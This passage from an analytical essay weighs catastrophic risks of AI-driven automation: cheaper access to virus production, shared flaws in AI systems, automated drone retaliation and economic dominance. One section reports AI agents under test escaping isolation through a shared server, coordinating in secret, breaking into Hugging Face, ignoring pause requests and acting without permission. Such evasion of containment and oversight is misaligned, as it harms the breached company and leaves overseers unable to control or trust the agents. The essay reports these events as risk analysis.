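Suppose that *q*, the chance that a person with the ability attempts an attack in a given year, is one in a million, and assume for simplicity that every attempt succeeds. If 10,000 people have the ability, the chance of an attack is about 1 per cent a year. If ten million people have it, the expected number of attacks is ten a year, and at least one is practically certain. Nobody knows the real value of *q*. It might also rise as access widens, because people who now have the ability have usually spent years in a profession with colleagues who know them, and new customers might have no such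 ties.

Automated services would increase *N*. They might also increase *s*, depending on how much they help beginners and what suppliers refuse to do.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the web and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the web. Both groups received safety training but no other instruction. Their five tasks together modelled the laboratory side of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

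Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

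The group with AI did slightly better on smaller measures. It was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of its members managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It suggests that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because much of the skill is easier to show than to describe.

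The trial is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Most participants' work took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants were also not allowed to study at home, which an attacker could do.

The participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy equipment or persuade anyone to sell them materials, yet more than nine in ten failed, whether or not they had a chatbot. The need for hands-on skill was therefore a real obstacle, and advice from the models of 2025 did little to remove it. The trial did not test what happens when a robot does the work, and Hong and colleagues list automated laboratory tools among the limits of their result.

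### What automated laboratories can do

A cloud laboratory is a highly automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by specifying their experiments in software. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened one in Boston in March 2026, with more than 70 instruments that researchers can use through a web browser. Researchers describe a procedure in ordinary language, and an AI agent works out whether the machines can run it and what it will cost. The company plans to move all its research services into its automated laboratory and get rid of traditional benches.

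AI can also design some of the experiments. In a project by Ginkgo and OpenAI, a model planned ways to make a certain protein. The project ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months and, by the partners' own account, cut the cost by 40 per cent (Yellowstone Public Radio, *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, 2026). Other scientists have not yet reviewed the project's paper. Two of Ginkgo's founders stress that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

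Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments. According to *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved no living cells or animals, and Turner says they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that people also keep other automated laboratories running.

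All this human work happens on the supplier's side, however. A customer of AutoDNA could benefit from expertise he lacks, because other people have built it into the system. It would make little difference to him whether the supplier had automated everything or still employed a few technicians. This route could therefore become available long before robots run steelworks.

Contract laboratories with human staff have long sold similar work. Automation makes it cheaper and means that fewer employees see a job and might question its purpose. Employees do not always question their work, however, as the example of Aum's ordinary members shows.

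Access is narrower in practice than the technology would allow. Taipei Times (2022) described two earlier companies, Emerald and Strateos, as open "in theory" to anyone with a laptop and a credit card. Filippa Lentzos, a biosafety expert at King's College London, told The Guardian that laboratories say they work only with trusted partners but are also very keen to expand their market. Ginkgo invited researchers from universities and drug companies to try its service. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* says there are fewer cloud labs than some warnings imply, and expresses concern that exaggeration will lose biosecurity its allies.

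### What screening can catch

A supplier can check who its customers are and whether they have a legitimate reason for the work. It can also check whether the experiment or product they order looks dangerous. The cloud laboratories in The Guardian's article said that they review every planned experiment and have systems that flag or reject anything that appears illegal or dangerous. They also said that complete digital records make their customers easier to monitor than people in an ordinary laboratory.

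The Aum case is a strong reply to the claim that automation puts weapons within anyone's reach. Aum worked in its own buildings, where only its members could see what it was doing. A cloud laboratory would have recorded each step and the name of whoever paid for it. If fear of a traceable purchase drove the cult away from legitimate suppliers, a service that logs everything should deter a similar group even more.

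A record does no good if nobody acts on it, as happened with the untested samples from Aum's building. It also deters only people who mind getting caught, and Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people who might not care. With a contagious disease, identifying the culprit afterwards would be too late, so the supplier has to refuse the job before it starts.

The more people who can place an order, the more reliable the refusals must be. In the example above with ten expected attacks a year, screening that stops 99 per cent of attempts leaves about a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the screening would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts.

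Checking every order by hand would soon become impractical. The Ginkgo project with OpenAI averaged about 165 experiments a day, so a laboratory with many such customers would need software to do most of the checking. Approving only the original request is also not enough if an AI system plans each round of experiments from the results of the last one, because later rounds could include work that nobody has approved. Turner distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity; a laboratory can run without accidents and still do dangerous work for the wrong customer.

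A customer turned away by one supplier can try another, perhaps in a different country. Attackers would look for the supplier with the weakest checks, so the average quality of screening matters less than the quality at the worst firm that could do the job. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes cloud laboratories as a challenge for export controls. A foreign customer can use a machine remotely without it crossing a border. But a customer who receives only data does not yet have a weapon, so a laboratory could let many people run experiments and be far stricter about what physically leaves the building.

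Someone might also divide a project among several firms so that each saw only a harmless-looking part. He would then have to put the parts together himself, and unless he had a machine for that too, he would again need the skill that most of the novices in the trial lacked. Firms could guard against divided orders by sharing their records with a body that compares them, although drug companies would not want competitors to learn what they are working on.

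Privately owned machines are harder to control because the owner can do the work without going through a supplier. A manufacturer can build checks into a machine, but the owner has unlimited time to tamper with them. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers should sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone can buy a machine. If general-purpose robots become good enough to use ordinary laboratory equipment, restricting one kind of machine will achieve less, and much would depend on controlling the materials. This makes the supply bottlenecks in Martin's analysis more valuable, and it would be unwise to let them disappear just because an automated economy could produce the materials cheaply.

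For now, hired laboratories look less worrying than the same equipment in private hands, provided that suppliers refuse dangerous work. But limiting the work to a few monitored providers gives whoever monitors them power over research. Bostrom's general remedy goes much further and includes real-time surveillance of everybody, which would be very useful to a leader who wanted to attempt a coup. Martin acknowledges that measures against terrorists can conflict with the need to keep surveillance from spreading. Licensing a few kinds of equipment is a far smaller step than watching the whole population. But if a few providers did all the sensitive work, anyone who broke into their computers might be able to place an order without screening.

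## Attacks on an economy run by a few AI systems

Someone who breaks into an automated laboratory's computers controls one laboratory. If the AI model running that laboratory also ran banks, power stations and hospitals, the same method might work on all of them. The attacker could then do harm by stopping the economy, without having to order a weapon.

Automation could turn one attack into a failure across the economy in three ways. Only a few companies can afford to train leading models, so many firms may end up running the same ones, with the same flaws. Automated systems would also act on each other's outputs, often before anyone could check them. And firms that no longer needed staff would lose the people who could do the work by hand while the systems were down.

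Automated trading can disrupt a stock market within minutes. On 6 May 2010 trading programs reacted to each other's sales, and American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A five-second pause in one futures market helped prices recover. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices, but some errors elsewhere in an automated economy, such as a wrong dose given in a hospital, could not be undone.

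### Ten suppliers and one flaw

Suppose ten suppliers of AI systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or about once in 10^20 years. If all ten share one flaw with the same 1 per cent chance of causing a failure, they fail together once a century on average.

The suppliers together average one failure per decade, whether they fail independently or share a flaw. If they fail independently, at least one fails in 9.6 per cent of years, but its customers can usually switch to another. If they share a flaw, failures occur in only 1 per cent of years, but all the suppliers fail at once and customers have no alternative. Each supplier's own risk is 1 per cent a year either way, so a supplier that considers only that risk has no reason to care whether the flaw is shared.

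Real suppliers are neither fully independent nor identical, but even a small shared risk matters. If a hundredth of each supplier's risk comes from a shared flaw, all ten fail together about once in 10,000 years. Adding more suppliers with the same flaw would not lower that rate.

The suppliers must also be able to replace one another. If one ran the steelworks and another the power stations, any single failure could stop the whole chain. With ten independent systems, the chain would then stop in 9.6 per cent of years, compared with 1 per cent for one shared system.

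Deliberate attacks change the odds of all the systems failing together, because an attacker can break into one after another and wait until he controls them all. If he has an even chance against each of ten different systems, he gets into all ten about once in a thousand tries. If AI tools raise his chance against each to 90 per cent, he succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Using different systems therefore protects much less against a very skilled attacker.

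### Martin's cascading collapse

Martin's rating for a cyberattack on an automated economy is based on a story in which a rogue state hires hackers to take revenge for an earlier attack on its censorship system. The hackers attack another country's financial services with a virus that rewrites its own code to avoid detection. Most of these services have run on the same software since an overhaul six months earlier, which was meant to make them more secure.

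The virus spreads within hours to the rest of the country's network of AI services, and a few hours later to the rest of the world. Banking fails, then health care, transport and defence. The operators cannot work out what is wrong and have no backup. Within days, tens of millions of people lose access to their savings and medical records, and within weeks there are bank runs and looting. The virus later turns out to have exploited, by chance, a flaw in chips from a manufacturer that supplies much of the world. Experts have to rebuild many of the systems from scratch, and the effects last for decades.

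The hackers in this scenario plan a limited, deniable attack and lose control of it, so the catastrophe doesn't require any of the rare people who would destroy civilisation and accept their own destruction. The scenario assumes a lot of bad luck, since the software and the chips each have a flaw, and managers who automated nearly everything without keeping an alternative.

Martin sees some tension in this scenario, because a society would have to be competent enough to automate its economy and careless enough to leave it open to attack. He thinks a well-designed automated economy might be less fragile than the present one. But he also cites evidence that inputs designed to make one language model misbehave often work on quite different models. If that remains true, models from ten suppliers may share more flaws than their customers realise.

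In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) makes the related point that AI could have fewer accidents than the people it replaces and still cause more harm, if each mistake can bring down a whole interconnected system. Measuring safety by how often errors occur would not capture this risk.

### A real outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. As in Martin's story, one piece of shared software disrupted many industries on the same day. But there was no attacker, the fault did not spread from machine to machine, and most services recovered within days.

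CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 100,000 technicians would need about 21 hours each, or less than three working days. A tenth as many technicians would need more than five working weeks. Robots could make up for the missing technicians unless the update had crashed them too.

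### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured hacking skill, and the company had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the activity came from copies of one unreleased model. They left each other messages and reached the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software, then looked online for ways to pass the test.

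METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, investigated the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files.

The agents also divided up the work. Some looked for security flaws, some looked for login details, and others focused on coordination. When one agent found a way in, the rest could use it. Some dropped their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group. One paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

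The agents got in even though they made mistakes and their coordination was far from perfect. OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Hugging Face told a meeting of security professionals that the agents repeated steps they had already finished and hid their tracks poorly, according to a Greek Newsbeast report, *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*.

People missed several chances to intervene. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the managers who handled a security problem with the server in early July did not realise that the agents were using it to communicate. Rebuilding the server erased the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

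Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and login credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or the software it distributes. Altered software could have started a cascade by spreading the attack to the companies that use it.

The incident does not fit the definition of misuse used here very well, since nobody told the agents to attack another company. It is still relevant because it makes the idea of hundreds of copies of one model combining against a real target much less speculative, and a hostile operator could give the copies a common goal and a working communication channel from the start. The agents never tried to stop a country's banks or hospitals, so the incident does not show that they could.

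The investigators' findings also have limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it had not.

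### How well the defences would work

Hugging Face's response gives the best evidence on both AI defence and having a choice of suppliers. The company says AI helped it detect the intrusion and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first would not analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

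The company got help from a model it controlled itself. Trying more commercial suppliers would have been little use if they all applied the same kind of safeguard. Having a model of one's own is a slightly different kind of diversity from having independent suppliers, which Forethought recommends as a protection against coups. A hospital or power company might need both.

Even with AI helping to defend it, Hugging Face took three days to notice the agents, according to Newsbeast, and its staff had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. The company warned that organisations without its expertise might find such an attack harder to handle. A small water company would presumably buy its protection, and if most water companies bought the same product, that product would be another shared point of failure, like the CrowdStrike security product that received a faulty update.

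Martin accepts that defensive AI could reduce the risk of cyberattacks if it improved faster than offensive AI. Bales leaves this possibility out because he is interested in how things could go badly wrong, so his paper is a poor basis for estimating which side will win. More than 100 companies signed an open letter in August warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-powered attacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Many of the signatories probably sell AI or security products, but their warning is consistent with what happened at Hugging Face.

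Isolation looks weaker as a defence after this incident. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but they all needed software from the same server and escaped through it. Cotra told Axios that concentrating on more secure test environments was a "losing battle", because the agents would be much more capable in six months. She was talking about agents that try to escape from a test. Separating one company's systems from another's may be easier, since a steelworks does not need to accept instructions from a bank. Limits on how fast automated systems can act would also help, but a firm that added delays would lose some of the speed it had paid for.

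Manual control worked well in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. This requires people who know what to do and equipment they can operate. The factories in Binder's faster growth estimates leave out whatever exists only for employees. That would make them cheaper, but nobody could run them by hand during an emergency.

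People would not need to run everything by hand, however. If the economy had grown 20-fold, they might keep only a twentieth of production going and still match the whole economy's output before the boom. If that twentieth included food, water and electricity, most people could survive. A government could require those industries to keep manual controls and practise using them, at a modest cost compared with the economy's output.

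Faster repairs would help with all of these problems, but only once the fixes are installed. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, hitting organisations that had not installed the fix. Bales puts the cost to Britain's National Health Service at £92 million.

### When a collapse would last

Martin thinks a collapse like the one in his story could kill millions of people, roughly as many as a major non-nuclear war, but considers human extinction very unlikely. If people survived, the collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovered.

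An economy that can grow quickly can also recover quickly. If a fraction *f* of its productive equipment survives and it grows at rate *g*, it returns to its old size after

*T* = ln(1/*f*)/*g*

An economy left with a tenth of its equipment would replace what it lost in less than four years at a continuous growth rate of 60 per cent a year, and in 77 years at 3 per cent. Recovery could be faster after a software attack, which usually leaves most machinery intact. But the calculation assumes that every necessary industry survives in the right proportions. If every chip factory stopped and none could restart without new chips, the effective growth rate would be zero until somebody found another way to make chips.

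People also can't wait four years for food. Whether they survive the first months depends on stocks and on how soon somebody can restore basic services. After that, a collapse could still become permanent if malware kept infecting every system people rebuilt, or if nobody had an uninfected copy of the software and designs. Storing such copies offline is cheap. A war that started during the crisis might do more lasting damage than the original attack, especially if automated weapons escalated it. Bales argues more generally that several harms from AI could interact to cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. Such a combination seems more likely to cause permanent collapse than a virus by itself.

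Japan and West Germany recovered from enormous destruction in the Second World War, and by the late 1950s both were richer than they had been before it. They still had millions of people who knew how to run a factory. In a fully automated economy, the last plant operators might have retired decades before an attack, and the survivors would have to learn from manuals or find an AI system that still worked.

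## States and companies that can supply themselves

A country that could rebuild its economy from its own mines and factories after an attack could also do without trading partners. It would be safe from embargoes but have one less reason to stay on good terms with its neighbours. Critch and Tsimerman base two of their five stories on this kind of independence, one about states and the other about robotics companies.

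### From a border incident to a general war

In the story about states, robots take over more and more of mining, farming, manufacturing and arms production, and cheap solar power makes imported fuel less important. Countries trade less, partly because they can supply more of their own needs and partly because governments want sovereignty even where trade would be more efficient. Each government comes to see the others as expendable and assumes they see it the same way, and when one prepares for war, the others do too.

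Meanwhile, drones replace soldiers, and governments promote drone battles as a way to save lives and money. Human operators command the fleets at first, but AI systems take over because they can coordinate tens of millions of machines at once. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by writing stricter "red lines" into the drones' instructions. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones hit back too hard and cross a line themselves. Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it difficult and fear looking weak, so the drones keep fighting until almost everyone is dead.

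| Link in the story | What machines must be able to do | What people must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Countries trade less | Run mines, farms and factories with little labour | Independence over cheaper imports |
| Governments see each other as expendable | Nothing further | To prepare for war instead of finding other ties |
| Drones replace soldiers | Fight better and more cheaply than people | To buy them and let AI command them |
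| Retaliation becomes automatic | Detect a violation and respond | Rules that no person has to confirm |
| One clash sets off the next | Respond faster than people can negotiate | Rules that answer each attack with a bigger one |
| The war outlasts its leaders | Repair and supply the fleets without people | Not to stop it, or to keep no means of stopping it |

Every row includes a political choice, so governments could break the chain at any point and still keep their automated farms. Only the last row needs nearly self-sufficient production. A fleet built by human workers could kill hundreds of millions of people before it ran out of spare parts. That would be worse than any war so far, though it would not be omnicide.

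### Whether trade keeps the peace

The story assumes that countries fight more readily when they trade less. Political scientists disagree about this, as *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder 2015) explains. Liberals think trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it. Realists think dependence makes a state vulnerable, and that the state may try to escape this by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Considerable evidence supports both views.

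Dale Copeland tries to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War*, the book that Snyder reviews. He argues that leaders who expect trade to continue have a reason to keep the peace, while those who fear losing access to raw materials and markets have more reason to start a crisis.

Suppose trade with a neighbour is worth 10 a year, and a war would gain territory worth 50 but end the trade. A government that expects the trade to last another ten years would give up 100 to gain 50, even before counting losses from the fighting. A government with the same trade today that expects an embargo in a year would give up only 10. Japan, which depended heavily on American oil, attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off the supply.

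On this view, a self-sufficient state would have little trade to lose by fighting, but it would also have no embargo to fear and less need to seize anyone's oil. The transition would be more dangerous, because some countries would still need imports and expect to lose them. In Critch and Tsimerman's account, states become self-sufficient together. Real countries would probably get there at different speeds, and the slower ones might feel cornered.

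Statistical work gives the story some support. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) examines military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. It finds that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but that countries more open to trade with the whole world were more likely to fight. The paper's explanation is that a country with many trading partners depends less on any one of them, so it loses less trade by going to war with that one. A robot factory at home could have the same effect as another foreign supplier, though this is an extrapolation, since no country in the data could supply itself with everything. The paper also counts displays of force in which nobody fired as conflicts, so its findings are better evidence about border incidents than about world wars.

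### Rules that retaliate by themselves

The drones' rules cause a general war because they make each response both automatic and larger than the attack before it. If each response is 1.2 times as large, then after 60 exchanges the attacks are more than 50,000 times as large as the first. If each response is only 0.8 times as large, the fighting dies down, and all the attacks together do five times the damage of the first.

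One restrained country may be enough to prevent the spiral. If it answers each attack with 0.6 times the force and its opponent answers with 1.5 times, the fighting shrinks by a tenth with every full round. The restrained country would have to accept some damage without hitting back equally hard, and the leaders in the story think their voters won't forgive that.

The speed of the exchanges determines whether anyone can change the rules in time. Diplomats have two months before the sixtieth exchange if there is one a day, but only a minute if there is one a second.

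Leaders might still want rigid rules, because a threat that nobody can call off is easier to believe. But a rigid rule also responds to false alarms. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false. If a rule had required a launch on the computer's warning, his judgment would have made no difference.

Limiting the size of any automatic response, and requiring a person to approve anything larger, would remove most of the danger while letting every factory stay automated. In a battle between drones, countries would be under pressure to skip approval, because one that waits might lose its fleet to one that doesn't. That pressure is much weaker for the decision to attack another country's cities, which is the decision that would make the war a catastrophe. Martin, who scored the thirteen misuse scenarios, puts automated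 strategic command among the medium-term risks and considers cyberattacks and biological weapons more urgent.

### Turning output into weapons

Binder points out that war planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to find out how quickly industry could switch to making arms. He argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, without defence workers and with ever fewer soldiers. A small country with a large robot industry could then have far more firepower than a much more populous country without one.

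If two economies double every year, one with a two-year head start stays four times as large as the other. When one economy grows faster than another of equal size, its relative lead keeps widening. For example, at continuous growth rates of 0.8 and 0.4 a year, the faster economy has e^((0.8 − 0.4) × 2), or about 2.2, times the output of the slower one after two years and about 7.4 times after five.

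During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that when every unit can fire at any enemy unit, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. In his model, 4,000 drones would wipe out 1,000 equally good drones and lose about 130 of their own. The smaller side would need drones 16 times as effective to fight to a draw.

However, a country that outproduces its rival does not necessarily have more drones. A country with a quarter of its rival's output can build as many weapons if it spends 20 per cent of its output on them and its rival spends 5 per cent. A fourfold lead in production is therefore decisive only if the leader also spends heavily on weapons, or if its rival can't or won't.

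Nuclear weapons make comparing factories even less conclusive, and Critch and Tsimerman do not mention them in their story about states. The Soviet Union produced far less than the United States but could still deter it. If a country has 200 warheads and its enemy can stop 95 per cent of them, ten get through. To let only one through, the enemy would have to stop 99.5 per cent.

A very large lead might eventually achieve that. An automated economy could mass-produce interceptors, as well as drones that track submarines and mobile launchers. Martin lists automation that undermines nuclear deterrence as one way AI could lead to war. A government that expected its deterrent to stop working in two years would have a reason to act now, much like one that expected to lose its oil. The lead might frighten a nuclear-armed rival into starting a war long before the leader could win one safely.

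### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might not need to fight if it could simply become much larger than all the others. Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He expects growth to speed up after AGI because more output pays for more machine labour, which produces more output. In his illustration, a country with output *Y*₀ at the start has, after *t* years,

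*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *k* sets how strongly size increases growth. Suppose one country has an output of 2 and initially grows at 20 per cent a year, and another has an output of 1 and grows at 10 per cent. After four years their outputs are 10 and 1.7, so the larger country has gone from twice the smaller one's output to six times. A year later the formula breaks down, because it gives the larger country infinite output.

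In Binder's calculation, by contrast, a large country grows no faster than a small one that uses the same methods. Davidson's argument, unlike Binder's, therefore depends on larger economies improving their technology faster and keeping the improvements to themselves.

One objection Davidson considers is that the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

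No country can produce everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce its output. If output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's total would still produce more than half. It might accept the loss if its economy could recover within a few years, or it might reduce its trade gradually.

Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads the hardest to answer. The leader has to invent things that others can copy, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. He also expects AI companies to sell their services to foreign factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort might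 come from a small group that had seized power, or from democracies working together against authoritarian rivals.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would leak less once only AI systems knew them, and that even a small nation could outgrow everyone if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. Attacks and embargoes are large exceptions. Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, yet a country that openly restricted its exports to dominate the world would give the others the gloomy expectations that worry Copeland. Governments are willing to restrict AI exports, at least briefly. Binder reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

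*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the same question by simulating competition between a leader and a follower 4,000 times, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap between them tended to close in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

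Much of this result comes from the ranges the parameters were drawn from, and the percentages are not probabilities. The parameter for whether a technological lead reinforces itself ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the draws. Among the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, it was positive in 96 per cent. The simulations are more informative about when a follower can still act. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's chips and hardware, imposed once the leader had five times the follower's income. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6 per cent of the cases with it.

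### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build an automated industry. They also discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Rich countries' economies have doubled roughly every 30 years, so the 30-year figure makes sense if output grows because technology improves. It makes much less sense for the growth Binder describes, in which a country builds more of the same factories.

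An authoritarian government has an obvious advantage because it can hold down consumption and override objections to new power plants. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.59 a year, Binder's figure for emergency use with delays, if they reinvested their whole surplus. If one reinvests 80 per cent of its surplus and the other 50 per cent, the first has about 2.4 times the second's output after five years.

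China is the most relevant example. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a system that is built to expand production quickly and tolerates the resulting waste. The commentary calls the system formidable, although it is inefficient by the usual financial measures. Waste would matter even less if machines made everything cheap.

Autocracies in general have a less impressive growth record. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared democracies with institutionalised autocracies, which have working institutions, and personalist ones, where one person or a small elite holds power. Institutionalised autocracies grew about as fast as democracies. The personalist ones accounted for autocracies' slower growth, through some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

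AI that replaces officials and soldiers would make it easier for one person to rule alone, so an automated state might drift towards the kind of autocracy whose economies have grown slowly. But some causes of that slow growth might disappear, since a ruler who owned the factories would not need private investors. The evidence comes from economies that rely on human workers. It doesn't justify a confident prediction that authoritarian states will win, and it offers little reassurance to democracies that block all new construction.

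### Companies against governments

Critch and Tsimerman's other story begins with AI companies handing most of their research to AI in 2025. Humanoid robots can do almost any job by 2027, and by 2029 private robot fleets mine and manufacture enough to build more robots. If Binder is right that AI is not yet close to AGI, this timetable is too fast.

In the story, political parties then take opposite sides on the robotics companies. Legislatures fail to regulate the companies, except in fairly authoritarian countries, which effectively nationalise them. Employees begin to trust their companies more than the state to protect them. Those who disagree resign, so the remaining staff become more hostile to government. The companies build more robots than their customers want.

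In one scenario, spy drones from an authoritarian country enter a company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad. Its own government sends in the police, and the executives respond with a secret cyberattack on that government, which traces the attack and uses military force. Robotics companies elsewhere see this as a threat to themselves, and several civil wars begin. One company secretly develops a biological weapon and a vaccine for its staff, then releases the weapon to force a settlement. The negotiations fail and most people die.

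Automation provides the robots, the company's ability to defend itself and the means to build a hidden laboratory. The other steps depend on human decisions, including the failure to pass a law, the attack abroad and the release of the weapon. Self-sufficiency matters most for the laboratory, because a company that makes its own equipment and materials doesn't need suppliers or hired laboratories that could refuse a suspicious order.

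The employees are a weak point in the plot. Those who resign know a good deal about the company and are free to talk to the government. A secret vaccine would also be hard to hide from the people who received it. The story would be more coherent if the company had no staff left, but then nobody would need to become loyal to it.

A company also depends on the state in ways that robots don't change. Its mines are on land that a government controls, and officials can find its data centres. They could arrest the executives or cut off the electricity while the robot fleet was still small. The scenario therefore depends heavily on deadlocked legislatures, because the company has to remain beyond control for years while everyone watches it grow.

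Davidson estimates how long one company might take to outgrow the rest of the world. In his scenario, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world's in nine months. Davidson initially expected a doubling to take about a year right after AGI. At that pace, the company would need almost nine years, even if everyone else built nothing. He later added that very rapid progress in AI software could make the faster doubling more plausible. He still calls the whole scenario plausible but unlikely.

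### Chips, shells and drones

Advanced chips show how far states and companies are from self-sufficiency. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys the machines' mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, which need specialised chemicals from Japan. Davidson writes that no country could make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. No company is close to supplying itself either, and the leading AI companies buy or rent most of their computing equipment.

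According to Sytsma, building a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow between 6-fold and 90-fold in that time, so it would have to build chip factories much faster or slow its growth until they were ready. Chips are only a small part of all equipment, but a machine can be unusable if nobody will sell its owner one cheap part.

Stockpiles would help a country survive an embargo more than they would help it grow during one. If chips last five years, a country whose economy isn't growing could get through a fairly long embargo without any reserve. In an economy that doubles every year, a reserve as large as all the chips in use would last one year. A country that depends on foreign chips could therefore fight a war with the robots it has, but it could not sustain an industrial explosion without its suppliers.

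Arms production still depends on people. General Dynamics opened a highly automated artillery shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, in 2024 but planned to employ a few hundred workers there. Ukraine made more than a million drones that year, and people assembled most of them, often in small workshops. Some can steer themselves towards a target after jamming cuts the radio link, although a person has usually chosen the target. By August 2026, according to Binder, large language models could also fly drones, though this falls far short of commanding tens of millions of them.

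Ukraine's drones have also relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, even though China is Russia's most important trading partner. Ukraine has fought a large drone war while far from self-sufficient. Governments could similarly let machines decide whether to retaliate while people still work in every mine and factory that supplies those machines.

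## People whose work is no longer needed

Most adults live on earnings from their work, and most governments rely largely on taxes on those earnings and on what workers buy. If machines did all work more cheaply than people, neither firms nor governments would need these workers, and some writers fear that both would eventually stop looking after them. Such neglect could kill as many people as a major war.

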